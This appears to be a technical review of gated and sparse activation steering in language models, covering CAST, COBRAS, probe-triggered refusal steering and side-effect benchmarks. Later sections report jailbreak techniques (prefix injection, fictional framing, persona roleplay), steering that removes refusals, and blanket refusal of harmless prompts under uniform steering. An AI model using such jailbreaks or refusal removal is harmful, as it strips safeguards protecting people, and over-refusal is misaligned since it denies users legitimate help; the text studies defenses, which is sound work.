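# Gated and sparse activation steering: limiting side effects by choosing when and where to intervene

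## Activation steering and the damage it does when applied everywhere

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. While the model runs, an operator adds a fixed vector to its internal activations, which can make it more likely to agree with the user, for example, or to refuse dangerous requests. Because the weights don't change, the operator can strengthen, weaken or turn off the steering from one request to the next. The simplest form steers every input and every token, even where the target behaviour isn't relevant, and it also disturbs abilities and habits that nobody meant to change. Gated and sparse methods try to keep the intended effect and avoid much of the damage by steering only some inputs or only some tokens.

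### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (1,600 numbers long in GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward module, which works on each token separately. Neither module overwrites the vector. Each computes something and adds the result:

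$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feed-forward}_\ell$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is a token's vector as it enters layer $\ell$, and the running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The additive design makes steering easy, because a vector added at an intermediate layer stays in the sum until the output, and every later layer computes on the altered value.

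The model processes all the prompt's tokens together, then generates the answer one token at a time, feeding each new token back in before computing the next. An operator can steer prompt positions, generated positions or both. Steering even a single prompt token can affect the whole answer, because attention lets later tokens draw on earlier ones.

### Steering vectors, probes and features

The usual recipe for a steering vector is a difference of means. The researcher collects texts that show a behaviour and texts that do not, records the activations of both groups at one layer, averages each group and subtracts:

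$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used multiple-choice questions to build the steering vector $v$. They ran each question twice, once ending in the answer letter that matched the behaviour and once in the other letter, so that subtracting one run's activations from the other's cancels nearly everything except the behaviour. The strength $\alpha$ sets how far the operator moves the activations along $v$.

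Activation steering assumes that models encode concepts as directions, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. In their survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) find much stronger support for the claim that some features are linear than for the claim that all are. They also argue that if a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions (the superposition hypothesis), the directions must overlap, so steering along one also shifts others.

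A linear probe uses a direction for reading. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained one probe for each attention head, the parallel units that make up an attention module, to tell true answers from false ones. The probe multiplies the head's activation $x$ by a learned vector $\theta$ and squashes the result into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \text{sigmoid}(\langle \theta, x \rangle)$$

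In LLaMA-7B the best head reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out examples, where guessing gives 50%.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find directions without labelled examples. An SAE is a separate network that learns to express an activation as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. We can therefore use a feature as a detector, by checking whether it is active, and as a steering vector, by adding its direction to the activation.

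### Gates and schedules

One equation covers most of the methods in this field:

$$h' = h + g \, \alpha \, v$$

Steering adds a vector to the activation, multiplied by a strength and a gate $g$ that ranges from 0 to 1. When $g = 0$, the activation is unchanged. Uniform steering sets $g = 1$ for every input and token.

Some gates depend on the model's current state. A prompt-level gate is set once, from the model's state on the prompt, and keeps that value for the whole response, as in conditional activation steering. A token-level gate is recomputed at every token, as in methods that scale the steering strength by a classifier's output. A schedule depends only on position. For example, it might steer only the first few generated tokens, regardless of what the text is about. Steering few positions is called positional sparsity, and the fraction of tokens that a method may steer is its intervention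 budget.

A state-dependent gate can trigger steering on the wrong input or fail to trigger it on the right one. A schedule doesn't check the model's state, so it can't misclassify an input, but it steers harmless and harmful requests alike and has to limit the damage by steering only a few tokens.

### Where the early methods intervened

In an early form of activation steering, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) added a vector at one layer to only some of the prompt's positions. Their paper, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, named the method Activation Addition, or ActAdd, and computed the vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". With a vector for weddings, GPT-2-XL produced wedding-related words in more than 90% of completions at the best layer, against roughly 2% without steering. Panickssery and colleagues judged the method unreliable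 across behaviours and prompts.

Inference-time intervention, a method from Li and colleagues, limits where it steers a model but not when. It ranks the attention heads by probe accuracy and shifts only the top few along their truthful directions, but it repeats the shift at every next-token prediction. It raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

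Contrastive activation addition, a standard baseline from Panickssery and colleagues, averages activation differences over hundreds of prompt pairs and adds the resulting vector to the residual stream at every position after the user's prompt. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multipliers degraded the text. They attributed this limit to steering at every position and suggested that steering fewer, better-targeted tokens might give a better trade-off. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) objects that the method adds the same amount regardless of how much of the behaviour the model already shows in that context, so the steering strength does not fully determine the outcome. A schedule can restrict which positions are steered, but accounting for context requires a method that reads the model's state.

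### The usual yardsticks

A side effect is any change in behaviour or ability other than the intended one, and a control set is a collection of examples that steering should not affect. Most papers check a few standard quantities.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better, and its logarithm is the cross-entropy. Turner and colleagues compared steered with unsteered perplexity on 300,000 web documents, half of them about weddings. The wedding vector improved prediction of wedding-related sentences and had little effect on the others. In their toxicity experiment on the OPT model, steering lowered toxicity from 0.134 to 0.112 but made the generated text less fluent, raising the disfluency score from 8.9 to 13.8. Li and colleagues tracked cross-entropy together with the Kullback–Leibler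 divergence, which measures how far steering moves the next-token distribution from the original.

The standard test of knowledge and problem-solving is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Panickssery and colleagues took ten questions from each subject, reduced them to two options, and recorded the probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the correct one. This was 0.63 without steering and ranged from 0.57 to 0.65 when they added or subtracted each of seven vectors. They concluded that steering had no significant effect. But random guessing would score 0.5, so the worst case, subtracting the hallucination vector, removed nearly half of the model's margin over guessing.

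Refusal of harmless prompts matters most for safety steering, because the simplest way to refuse every dangerous request is to refuse everything. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) left refusal-increasing steering out of their *SteeringSafety* benchmark because pushing all activations towards refusal makes a model refuse everything, and they expected to learn nothing from measuring that. A model can similarly avoid falsehoods by answering "I have no comment" every time, so TruthfulQA's main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness.

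### Strength, and why one operating point is not enough

Every one of these numbers depends on the strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out the dependence for a simplified transformer that has learned its training data perfectly. For small $\alpha$ the rise in cross-entropy is

$$\Delta \text{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \sum_j \pi_j \, \text{Var}_j(M)$$

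where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $j$ and $\text{Var}_j(M)$ measures how unevenly the vector favours some next tokens over others in that context. No term in $\alpha$ alone appears, because the trained model already sits at the minimum of its loss, and a small move in either direction can only make it worse. Doubling the strength quadruples the damage. At very high strength the steering vector swamps the residual stream, and the output stops depending on the prompt at all. On eleven real models the three authors found the predicted U-shape around zero and a plateau at the extremes. In between lies a range where the target behaviour has emerged and the text has not yet collapsed onto a few tokens, and its location varies from prompt to prompt.

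The formula also applies to sparse steering. Suppose a gate opens in a tenth of typical contexts. At the same strength, total damage falls to about a tenth of that from uniform steering, which is the appeal of gating. But if the operator steers ten times harder to make up for the lost effect, the damage in each steered context rises a hundredfold, and the total is ten times that of uniform steering. These figures are illustrative, because the quadratic law holds only near zero. Concentrating the steering helps only where a few tokens account for most of the behaviour, or where the gate stays closed on inputs that never needed steering.

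Testing at a single strength can make steering look harmless if the strength is low, or effective if it is high. In the experiments on contrastive activation addition, the MMLU check used multipliers of 1 and −1, while the showcase example of sycophantic text used 2 and −2 on a smaller model. Comparing methods fairly requires sweeping the strength, plotting each method's intended effect against its side effects, and checking which method achieves more of the intended effect at the same level of side effects.

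### What a uniform push changes

The broadest measurement of side effects comes from Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, who steered at every prompt token and every generated token. They studied 67 behaviours, from concision to the detection of harmful intent, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour and kept those that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted, which left 52, 52 and 47 vectors on the three models respectively. For each vector, they found the range of strengths that did not produce degenerate text and picked five values in it. At each value they sampled four responses per prompt on up to 96 prompts, which covered coding, emotional support, borderline-harmful requests and other settings, for a total of about 128,000 responses per model. A separate language model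 scored every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours, and the slope of each score against steering strength gave one cell of a cross-effect matrix.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for every behaviour steered. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. Random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points, so the effects come from the specific vectors rather than from perturbation in general. The number of side effects varied widely by behaviour. On Gemma-3-4B, steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering for detection of harmful intent changed 9. A single pattern, the contrast between longer, more elaborate answers and terser ones, accounted for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Because the steering strengths kept the text fluent, a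 perplexity check would probably have missed many of these effects.

The similarity between steering vectors is a poor predictor of their side effects. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors, explained at most 19% of the variation in held-out effects, and the best alternative measure reached 23%. Part of the reason is that side effects can be asymmetric. Among pairs with a significant effect in both directions, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness increased the disclosure of uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty reduced thoroughness. A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict both effects correctly. A small cosine similarity with the refusal direction also did not guarantee that refusals would not change.

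Ong and colleagues did better with a forecast that treats the two sides differently. They fitted a linear map $W$ that predicts later-layer activations from earlier ones on ordinary, unsteered text, carried the steering vector $v_i$ forward through it, and read the result with a probe $r_j$ for the other behaviour:

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = \langle W v_i, r_j \rangle$$

Among the largest predicted effects, this gave the right sign in 68–78% of cases, against 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. It predicted the size of effects less well, and simply knowing which behaviours are easily disturbed did better. All the scores come from a language-model judge. A second judge agreed closely with the first, but blind human ratings reproduced its ordering on only four of fifteen headline behaviours, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single cell.

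Siu and colleagues asked a narrower question, about safety. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to remove refusals, to reduce hallucination or to reduce bias, and then measured everything else on 18 datasets grouped into nine safety perspectives. With $y_d$ as the unsteered score on dataset $d$ and $y'_d$ as the steered one, effectiveness is the share of the remaining headroom that steering closes, averaged over the target datasets:

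$$\text{Effectiveness} = \text{mean}_d \left[ \frac{y'_d - y_d}{1 - y_d} \right]$$

Entanglement is the typical absolute drift on all the other datasets:

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\text{mean}_d \left[ (y'_d - y_d)^2 \right]}$$

Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling out. Four of the five steering methods in the benchmark modified every token, while contrastive activation addition modified only the tokens after the instruction.

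Social behaviours such as sycophancy degraded most, by up to 76%. Removing refusals reduced performance on commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political opinions by up to 25% to the right in one model and up to 28% to the left in another. Reasoning was barely affected, with entanglement below 2% throughout. Testing only on reasoning benchmarks would therefore have missed almost all of these side effects.

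These figures come mostly from a cautious setting, which discards any combination of layer and strength that changes the model's output too much on ordinary instructions. Dropping that filter raised effectiveness on refusal and hallucination but often more than doubled entanglement. Replacing the filter with a prompt-level gate kept the gain on refusal and brought entanglement back near the filtered level. On bias, the gate opened too often because the bias questions looked much like the ordinary prompts used to calibrate it. The benchmark does not isolate the effect of position, because its five methods not only steer different tokens but also use different vectors and apply them in different ways.

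Averages can also hide cases where steering suppresses the wrong outputs. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared pretrained and fine-tuned models in a study of social bias. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. The aggregate metrics masked this difference.

The broadest comparison of methods is SteerScope, an evaluation suite that Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, released in October 2026. They ran 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma-2, with 500 target concepts, and swept the strength wherever a method had one. A judge model scored how clearly each response expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. Against that they set eleven side-effect measures:

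- relevance to the user's instruction, and fluency;
- MMLU, a language-understanding suite, mathematics problems, and a test of exact instruction-following;
- TruthfulQA and two measures of social bias;
- compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones.

They rescaled each change by its measure's natural range and averaged the eleven rescaled changes with equal weight, so a composite score of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points.

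No activation method made either model express the target concept more strongly than a well-written prompt did without also causing more side effects. For the prompt baseline, another language model turned the concept into a short piece of context, which was placed before the user's instruction. For most methods with adjustable strength, side effects increased as the concept was expressed more strongly. Methods that learned their vectors by training tended to achieve a better tradeoff between the two than methods that computed them from averages. Some weak interventions improved off-target scores, but the gain vanished or reversed when the direction was flipped. This suggests that the off-target changes came from overlap between concepts rather than general degradation.

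Part of the suite repeated the test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The figures below are changes on the 0–2 scales for Gemma-2-2B on 50 concepts, with each method at the strength that gave its best overall score.

| Method | Gain in target concept (English) | Loss of fluency (English) | Loss of relevance (English) | Loss of relevance (other languages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
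| Difference-of-means vector | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Trained additive vector | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| A-PSR (token-level gate, all layers) | 1.31 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The difference-of-means vector, the main method in the early papers, produced a third of the gain that the prompt did and reduced fluency far more. Outside English, its gain was about the same, but it reduced relevance more than twice as much as in English.

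The targets in SteerScope come from a list of SAE features, many of them topics or styles that a prompt can request, so the result is weaker evidence about behaviours that prompts do not reliably control. The result also depends on weighting the eleven measures equally, and other weightings could change it. The suite also includes steering that is not uniform. A-PSR, the most effective activation method in the table, learns a gate that varies its strength from token to token. It beat the prompt on concept expression and kept most of its fluency, but it lost more than four times as much relevance to the user's request as the prompt did.

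## Deciding once, from the prompt

The standard prompt-level gate is conditional activation steering, or CAST. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced it to make a model refuse some requests and answer the rest, which uniform steering with a refusal vector can't do. CAST uses two vectors, one for detecting and one for steering:

$$h' = h + f(\text{sim}(h, \text{proj}_c h)) \, \alpha \, v$$

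The behaviour vector $v$ is an ordinary steering vector, in this case for refusal. The condition vector $c$ represents a class of prompts, such as harmful ones. The gate $f$ equals 1 if the similarity passes a threshold and 0 otherwise.

### Building the two vectors

Both vectors come from contrast sets. For the behaviour vector, Lee and colleagues combined 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests, with 100 pairs of typical response openings, each pairing a refusal ("Sorry I can't") with a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me"). This gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. Because the two halves of a pair differ only in the opening, the researchers averaged the activations over the opening alone. For the condition vector, they contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones and averaged over all of each prompt's tokens.

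The rest of the procedure is the same for both vectors and runs separately at each layer. It subtracts the overall mean from every activation, then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the activations vary most. That direction becomes the layer's vector. Unlike a difference of means, PCA ignores the labels, so it recovers the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts only if that contrast is the largest source of variation in the data. PCA also doesn't determine the vector's sign, because a direction and its opposite account for the same variation. The wrong sign on the behaviour vector would reduce refusals, but the condition vector's sign has no effect because the similarity test discards it.

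### What the similarity test measures

The test takes the part of $h$ that lies along $c$, called the projection, and computes the cosine of the angle between $h$ and that projection:

$$\text{proj}_c h = \frac{c \cdot h}{c \cdot c} \, c$$

$$\cos(h, \text{proj}_c h) = \frac{(c \cdot h)^2 / |c|^2}{|h| \, |c \cdot h| / |c|} = \frac{|c \cdot h|}{|h| \, |c|} = |\cos(h, c)|$$

The square in the numerator removes the sign. Take $c = (1, 0)$ and the activations $(3, 4)$ and $(-3, 4)$. Their projections onto $c$ are $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$, but both score $9 / (5 \times 3) = 0.6$. A linear probe with the same direction would separate them, giving 3 and −3.

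The score therefore measures how far an activation is from being perpendicular to $c$, regardless of sign. If harmful prompts have a cosine of 0.08 with $c$ and harmless ones 0.02, the gate should open above a threshold. If both cosines drop by 0.10, to −0.02 and −0.08, the gap between them is the same, but the scores become 0.02 for harmful prompts and 0.08 for harmless ones, so the gate has to open below a threshold instead. If the cosines are 0.03 and −0.03, the scores are equal and no threshold can separate the groups. Such shifts can easily arise because PCA finds $c$ from centred activations, while the test uses uncentred ones. Where the two groups fall relative to zero depends on the model's average activation at that layer.

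So the meaning of a condition vector doesn't determine whether the gate should open above or below the threshold, and the operator has to find the direction by trial for each model, layer and condition. In Lee and colleagues' settings, the gate for harmfulness opens above the threshold in four of their seven models and below it in three. Even within layer 7 of Hermes 2 Pro, the gate for harmful prompts opens when the score is under 0.048, while the gate for hate speech opens when it is over 0.029.

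In practice they apply tanh to each coordinate of the projection before taking the cosine, which they say gives more predictable behaviour. Tanh barely changes small numbers and pulls large ones towards 1 or −1. In the example above, both activations still score 0.6. But when $c$ has several non-zero coordinates, tanh changes the projection's direction, so the score no longer equals $|\cos(h, c)|$ exactly. With $c = (2, 1)$, the activations $(1, 3)$ and $(-3, 1)$ both have an absolute cosine of 0.71, but after tanh they score 0.84 and 0.55.

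That does not reliably recover the sign. Since $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh(x)$, any activation and its exact opposite still score the same. Tanh matters mainly when a few coordinates are very large, because it limits their influence. A projection of length 5 spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates has entries of about 0.08, which tanh leaves almost unchanged.

### Choosing the threshold and applying the push

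Lee and colleagues set the gate with a grid search. They run every training prompt through the model, record its similarity score at each layer, and then try combinations of layer, threshold and direction of comparison. They keep the combination with the highest F1 score, which balances the share of gate openings that are correct against the share of harmful prompts that open the gate. Thresholds don't carry over between models. Useful values lay between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro, but between 0.4 and 0.6 for the harmfulness condition on Zephyr. The training data contain as many harmless prompts as harmful ones, so the search tunes the gate for an even mix that real traffic rarely has. The operator still chooses the strength and layers of the behaviour vector by hand.

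The search covers only the first half of the layers, so the test usually finishes before the activations reach the steered layers. In Hermes 2 Pro, the test for harmful prompts runs at layer 7, and steering acts on layers 15 and 17 to 24 with a strength of 1.7.

The test runs only once, during the first full pass, when the model processes the prompt. If the gate opens, CAST adds the behaviour vector in every later pass, and so to every token the model generates. Otherwise the model runs unmodified. Testing therefore takes only one comparison per prompt, but the decision is final. If the gate opens by mistake, CAST steers the whole answer, and if a prompt looks harmless but leads to a harmful answer, CAST doesn't steer that answer.

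### How well it separates harmful from harmless prompts

In the main experiment, the condition vector came from 4,050 synthetic harmful prompts (90 for each of 45 harm categories) and 4,050 Alpaca instructions. The test set had 450 harmful prompts from the refusal benchmark Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless prompts from Alpaca. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused.

| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: uniform | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: uniform | Harmless: CAST |
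|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro (8B) | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat (1.8B) | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat (32B) | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMo SFT (7B) | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta (7B) | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| NeuralDaredevil (8B) | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
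| Danube 3 Chat (4B) | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |

Hermes 2 Pro went from refusing 19.3% of harmful prompts to 83.3%, while its refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. Uniform steering with the same vector made it refuse 98.0% of harmful prompts, but also 91.8% of harmless ones. The smaller Qwen model and OLMo show the same pattern. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose developers gave it refusal training, refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones.

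These figures also roughly show how often the gate opened. Suppose it opened on a share $r$ of the harmful prompts, and that Hermes 2 Pro refused those at its rate under uniform steering and the rest at its unsteered rate. Then $83.3 = 98.0r + 19.3(1 - r)$, which gives $r \approx 0.81$. The same calculation for harmless prompts gives about 1.5%. In other models, the main limit is the steering itself. Danube 3 refused only 77.1% of harmful prompts even under uniform steering, so a perfect gate could not have raised that rate much.

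The test was fairly easy. Alpaca instructions differ from harmful requests in topic as well as intent, so the experiment doesn't show how the gate handles a harmless question about, say, poisons. The harmful training prompts also closely resembled the test prompts, because a language model wrote them as variations on Sorry-Bench prompts. The scoring counted a response as a refusal if a classifier flagged it *or* if it contained a word or phrase from a list that included "sorry", "illegal" and "harm". A response that explained how to commit a crime and mentioned that it was illegal would therefore have counted as a refusal. This inflates the refusal rates both with and without steering, so the increases are more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

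### Rules that combine conditions

An operator can combine several condition vectors in one rule. Lee and colleagues built five, for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health consultations and crime planning, by having GPT-4o rewrite ordinary Alpaca prompts to fit each category. Each vector contrasts 700 prompts from its own category, repeated five times for balance, with 3,500 from the other categories and the original harmless prompts. With an OR rule, the gate opens if any one of the conditions passes its test:

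$$f = 1 \;\text{ if }\; s_{\text{hate}} > \theta_{\text{hate}} \;\text{ or }\; s_{\text{legal}} > \theta_{\text{legal}}$$

Here $s$ is a condition's similarity score. Each condition has its own layer, threshold and direction of comparison. Llama 3.1 Instruct already refused hate speech and crime planning, and steering made it also refuse legal and health questions while still answering ordinary ones. Subtracting the refusal vector for some categories could also remove existing refusals. Adding refusals for some categories while removing them for others worked less well, because the rules could conflict.

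Reversing a comparison makes the gate open on exactly the prompts that used to leave it closed. Doing this for the health condition makes the model refuse everything except health questions, without the operator having to list the other topics. The rule also worked on prompts about gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware, none of which were used to build the vectors.

Restricting a model to hate speech made it refuse other prompts more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions did. Lee and colleagues measured how far each category was from the rest in meaning, using the average cosine distance between sentence embeddings, and found that greater distance went with more refusals of off-topic prompts. This is probably because the rule uses a single threshold to separate the permitted category from everything else. One of the legal prompts was "Write three aspects of copyright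 law", which is close to an everyday request. If neighbouring categories get similar scores, a threshold loose enough to admit all the legal questions also admits some prompts from those categories, and a stricter one makes the model refuse legal questions that it should answer.

### Using the condition to choose the sign

A condition can also determine which way to steer. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied syllogisms, where language models tend to confuse a believable conclusion with one that follows from the premises. For example, "All dogs are animals, some animals are pets, so some dogs are pets" has a true conclusion but is invalid. They built a difference-of-means vector by subtracting the mean activation for wrongly judged arguments from the mean for correctly judged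 ones, and added it at the last token of the prompt.

Positive strengths generally improved accuracy on invalid arguments and negative strengths improved it on valid ones, so any fixed strength helped one group at the expense of the other. When the prompt contained no worked examples, two of the eight models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, did no better with any fixed strength between −3 and 3 than with no steering.

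Their method, K-CAST, chooses the sign separately for each argument. It stores the activations of labelled training arguments, finds the $k$ stored activations most similar to the new one, and takes a majority vote $\hat{y}$, which is 1 for valid and −1 for invalid:

$$h' = h - \hat{y} \, \alpha \, v$$

In the general steering equation, this method's gate is always 1 or −1, never 0, so every input is steered. Valentino and colleagues compared this method with an adapted form of CAST that has one condition vector for valid arguments and one for invalid ones, and chooses the sign by which vector gives the higher similarity.

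On Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0% with the adapted CAST and to 92.6% with K-CAST. The content effect, which averages the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible arguments and the gap between valid and invalid ones, fell from 17.5 points to 15.7 with the adapted CAST and 4.0 with K-CAST. On Qwen 2.5 3B, accuracy stayed near 85% with either method, and the content effect fell to 4.4 points with the adapted CAST and 5.2 with K-CAST. Storing individual examples instead of averages helped substantially on Llama but gave no advantage on Qwen.

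The gain on Llama may not reflect better reasoning. The vote predicts whether the argument is valid, which is the question the model has to answer, so pushing the model towards "valid" whenever the neighbours vote "valid" can raise accuracy on its own. The natural baseline for the 92.6% is the accuracy of using the vote directly as the answer. The side-effect checks also covered fixed-strength steering on other models, where perplexity on English text rose by 2.0% to 8.6%. They don't show how K-CAST would affect a prompt that contains no argument, which it would still push in one direction or the other.

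### Weakening the push on unfamiliar prompts

CAST opens its gate for a particular kind of content. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) presents COBRAS, whose support gate instead depends on whether a prompt resembles the examples used to derive the steering. COBRAS treats activations as points on a sphere and moves them from a region of undesired examples towards a region of desired ones. If a prompt lies far from both groups, the examples give little guidance on where to move it, so the gate weakens the steering.

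To measure familiarity, the method adds up how close the prompt's activation $x$ is to the undesired examples $h_j^-$, does the same for the desired examples $h_i^+$, and multiplies the two sums:

$$u(x) = -\log \left[ \sum_j a_j K(x, h_j^-) \, \sum_i b_i K(x, h_i^+) \right]$$

The function $K$ shrinks with distance, and the weights $a_j$ and $b_i$ come from fitting the path between the two groups. A high $u$ means an unfamiliar prompt. The method then computes $r(x)$, the fraction of familiar reference prompts with a lower $u$, and sets the gate to

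$$g(x) = \min \left\{ 1, \frac{1 - r(x)}{1 - p} \right\}$$

When the coverage $p$ is 0.7, a prompt that is less familiar than 85% of the reference prompts is steered at half strength, and one less familiar than all of them is not steered. COBRAS computes $g$ at the last token of the prompt and reuses it for the whole response, but a separate factor adjusts the strength at each token.

The steering data came from TruthfulQA. On Llama 3.1 8B, with $p = 0.7$, the gate averaged 0.85 on TruthfulQA prompts, 0.50 and 0.31 on two other sets of factual questions, 0.07 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 0.00 on MMLU. Part of this difference comes from prompt format, since the GSM8K and MMLU prompts included five worked examples, while the factual questions used the same instruction as TruthfulQA.

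Dalili and colleagues also built a simpler gate that uses only the distance to the $k$-th nearest undesired example and works with other steering methods. The table gives scores in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, first without the gate and then with it. The TruthfulQA column shows the share of answers that were both truthful and informative.

| Method | Gate | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
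| Unsteered | none | 43.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 |
| Contrastive activation addition | nearest-neighbour | 61.0 → 58.6 | 15.8 → 48.9 | 59.8 → 61.6 |
| ODESteer | nearest-neighbour | 62.5 → 58.2 | 20.4 → 49.5 | 60.4 → 61.6 |
| SphericalSteer | nearest-neighbour | 63.5 → 61.7 | 1.0 → 47.3 | 45.5 → 61.6 |
| COBRAS | nearest-neighbour | 68.1 → 63.6 | 1.3 → 47.7 | 48.5 → 61.6 |
| COBRAS | support, $p = 0.8$ | 68.1 → 64.8 | 1.3 → 48.6 | 48.5 → 61.6 |

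Without a gate, two of the four methods for steering toward truthfulness nearly eliminated the model's ability to solve mathematics problems. Adding either gate restored that ability but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 1.8 to 4.5 points. COBRAS reached the best TruthfulQA score, 68.1%, only with the gate off, when it solved 1.3% of the mathematics problems.

The nearest-neighbour gate is very sensitive to calibration. Its main setting is a quantile that determines how far a prompt can be from the examples before the gate halves the push. Raising this quantile from 0.98 to 0.995 cut accuracy on GSM8K from 47.5% to 11.6%. Dalili and colleagues attribute the drop to having calibrated the distance on questions with answers attached, when the gate receives only prompts. The support gate, which they calibrated on prompts, degraded more gradually, from 49.7% to 43.6% as $p$ rose from 0.6 to 0.9.

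Unlike CAST's "refuse everything except" rule, a familiarity gate leaves unfamiliar prompts unsteered, which protects abilities unrelated to the steering. But if the steering were meant to make a model refuse attacks, a new kind of attack could avoid it by being unfamiliar.

### A probe as the trigger

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, replaced CAST's similarity test with a linear probe, which keeps the sign that the test discards. They worked mainly on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model that carries information forward in a recurrent state instead of using attention. They run the probe once, on the prompt. If its estimate of harm exceeds a threshold, then throughout the response the gate adds a refusal vector to the output of selected layers before that output joins the residual stream. They used a difference of means as the refusal vector because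 the probe's own direction detected harm well but didn't control refusal.

The method does not test every token because the tokens a model generates after a harmful prompt also score as harmful. A token-level gate would therefore keep reopening and push all generations towards refusal.

The defence was tested on three kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), with 200 harmful requests for each. The gate cut the success rate from 98.0% to 5.0% for prefix injection (getting the model to start with a compliant phrase), from 87.0% to 16.5% for fictional framing, and from 81.5% to 30.0% for persona roleplay. In a separate test on 100 prompts that an attacker had optimised to beat the defence, the probe fired on all of them and the success rate fell from 15.0% to 1.0%.

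Steering every prompt with the same vector stopped just as many of the three jailbreaks as gated steering, but the model then refused 86% of harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous. With the gate, it refused 12%, the same as with no defence at all. That 12% is favourable because the probe's training data included prompts of the same kind. On OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless prompts outside that training data, the probe wrongly flagged 21% and the model refused 46.3%.

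Bosco and Srinivasan also tried a much simpler defence, which returns a fixed refusal message whenever the same probe fires. Steering only matched this rule, which refused 47.5% of OR-Bench-hard prompts, about the same as the gate. This raises a problem for any prompt-level gate used only for refusal, including CAST, because once the detector fires, the operator can send a standard message without running the model further. Steering is more clearly useful when no standard message would do, such as when the goal is to make answers more truthful.

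### What later papers tested under the name CAST

Later papers differ on when CAST runs its test. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) describes its CAST baseline as a token-level method whose gate tests the current activation at each step of generation. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025), which includes CAST in a comparison on toxicity, describes it as a yes-or-no choice based on the input. The original paper may have caused some of the confusion, because its main text mentions conditions in "the input or generated text", while its appendix states that the check happens only during the first full pass.

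Other baselines with the same name change more than the timing. The version in Valentino and colleagues' experiments chooses whether to add or subtract the steering vector, so it steers every input. The version in Bosco and Srinivasan's experiments has no condition vector. It uses their probe as the trigger and differs from their own gate in taking its refusal direction from the residual stream and steering there. That baseline recorded a 100% attack success rate, but only about a tenth of its responses to harmful prompts were coherent, and the judge counted the incoherent text as compliance. The result is evidence about that refusal direction on Falcon-Mamba, but it doesn't measure how well the similarity test works.

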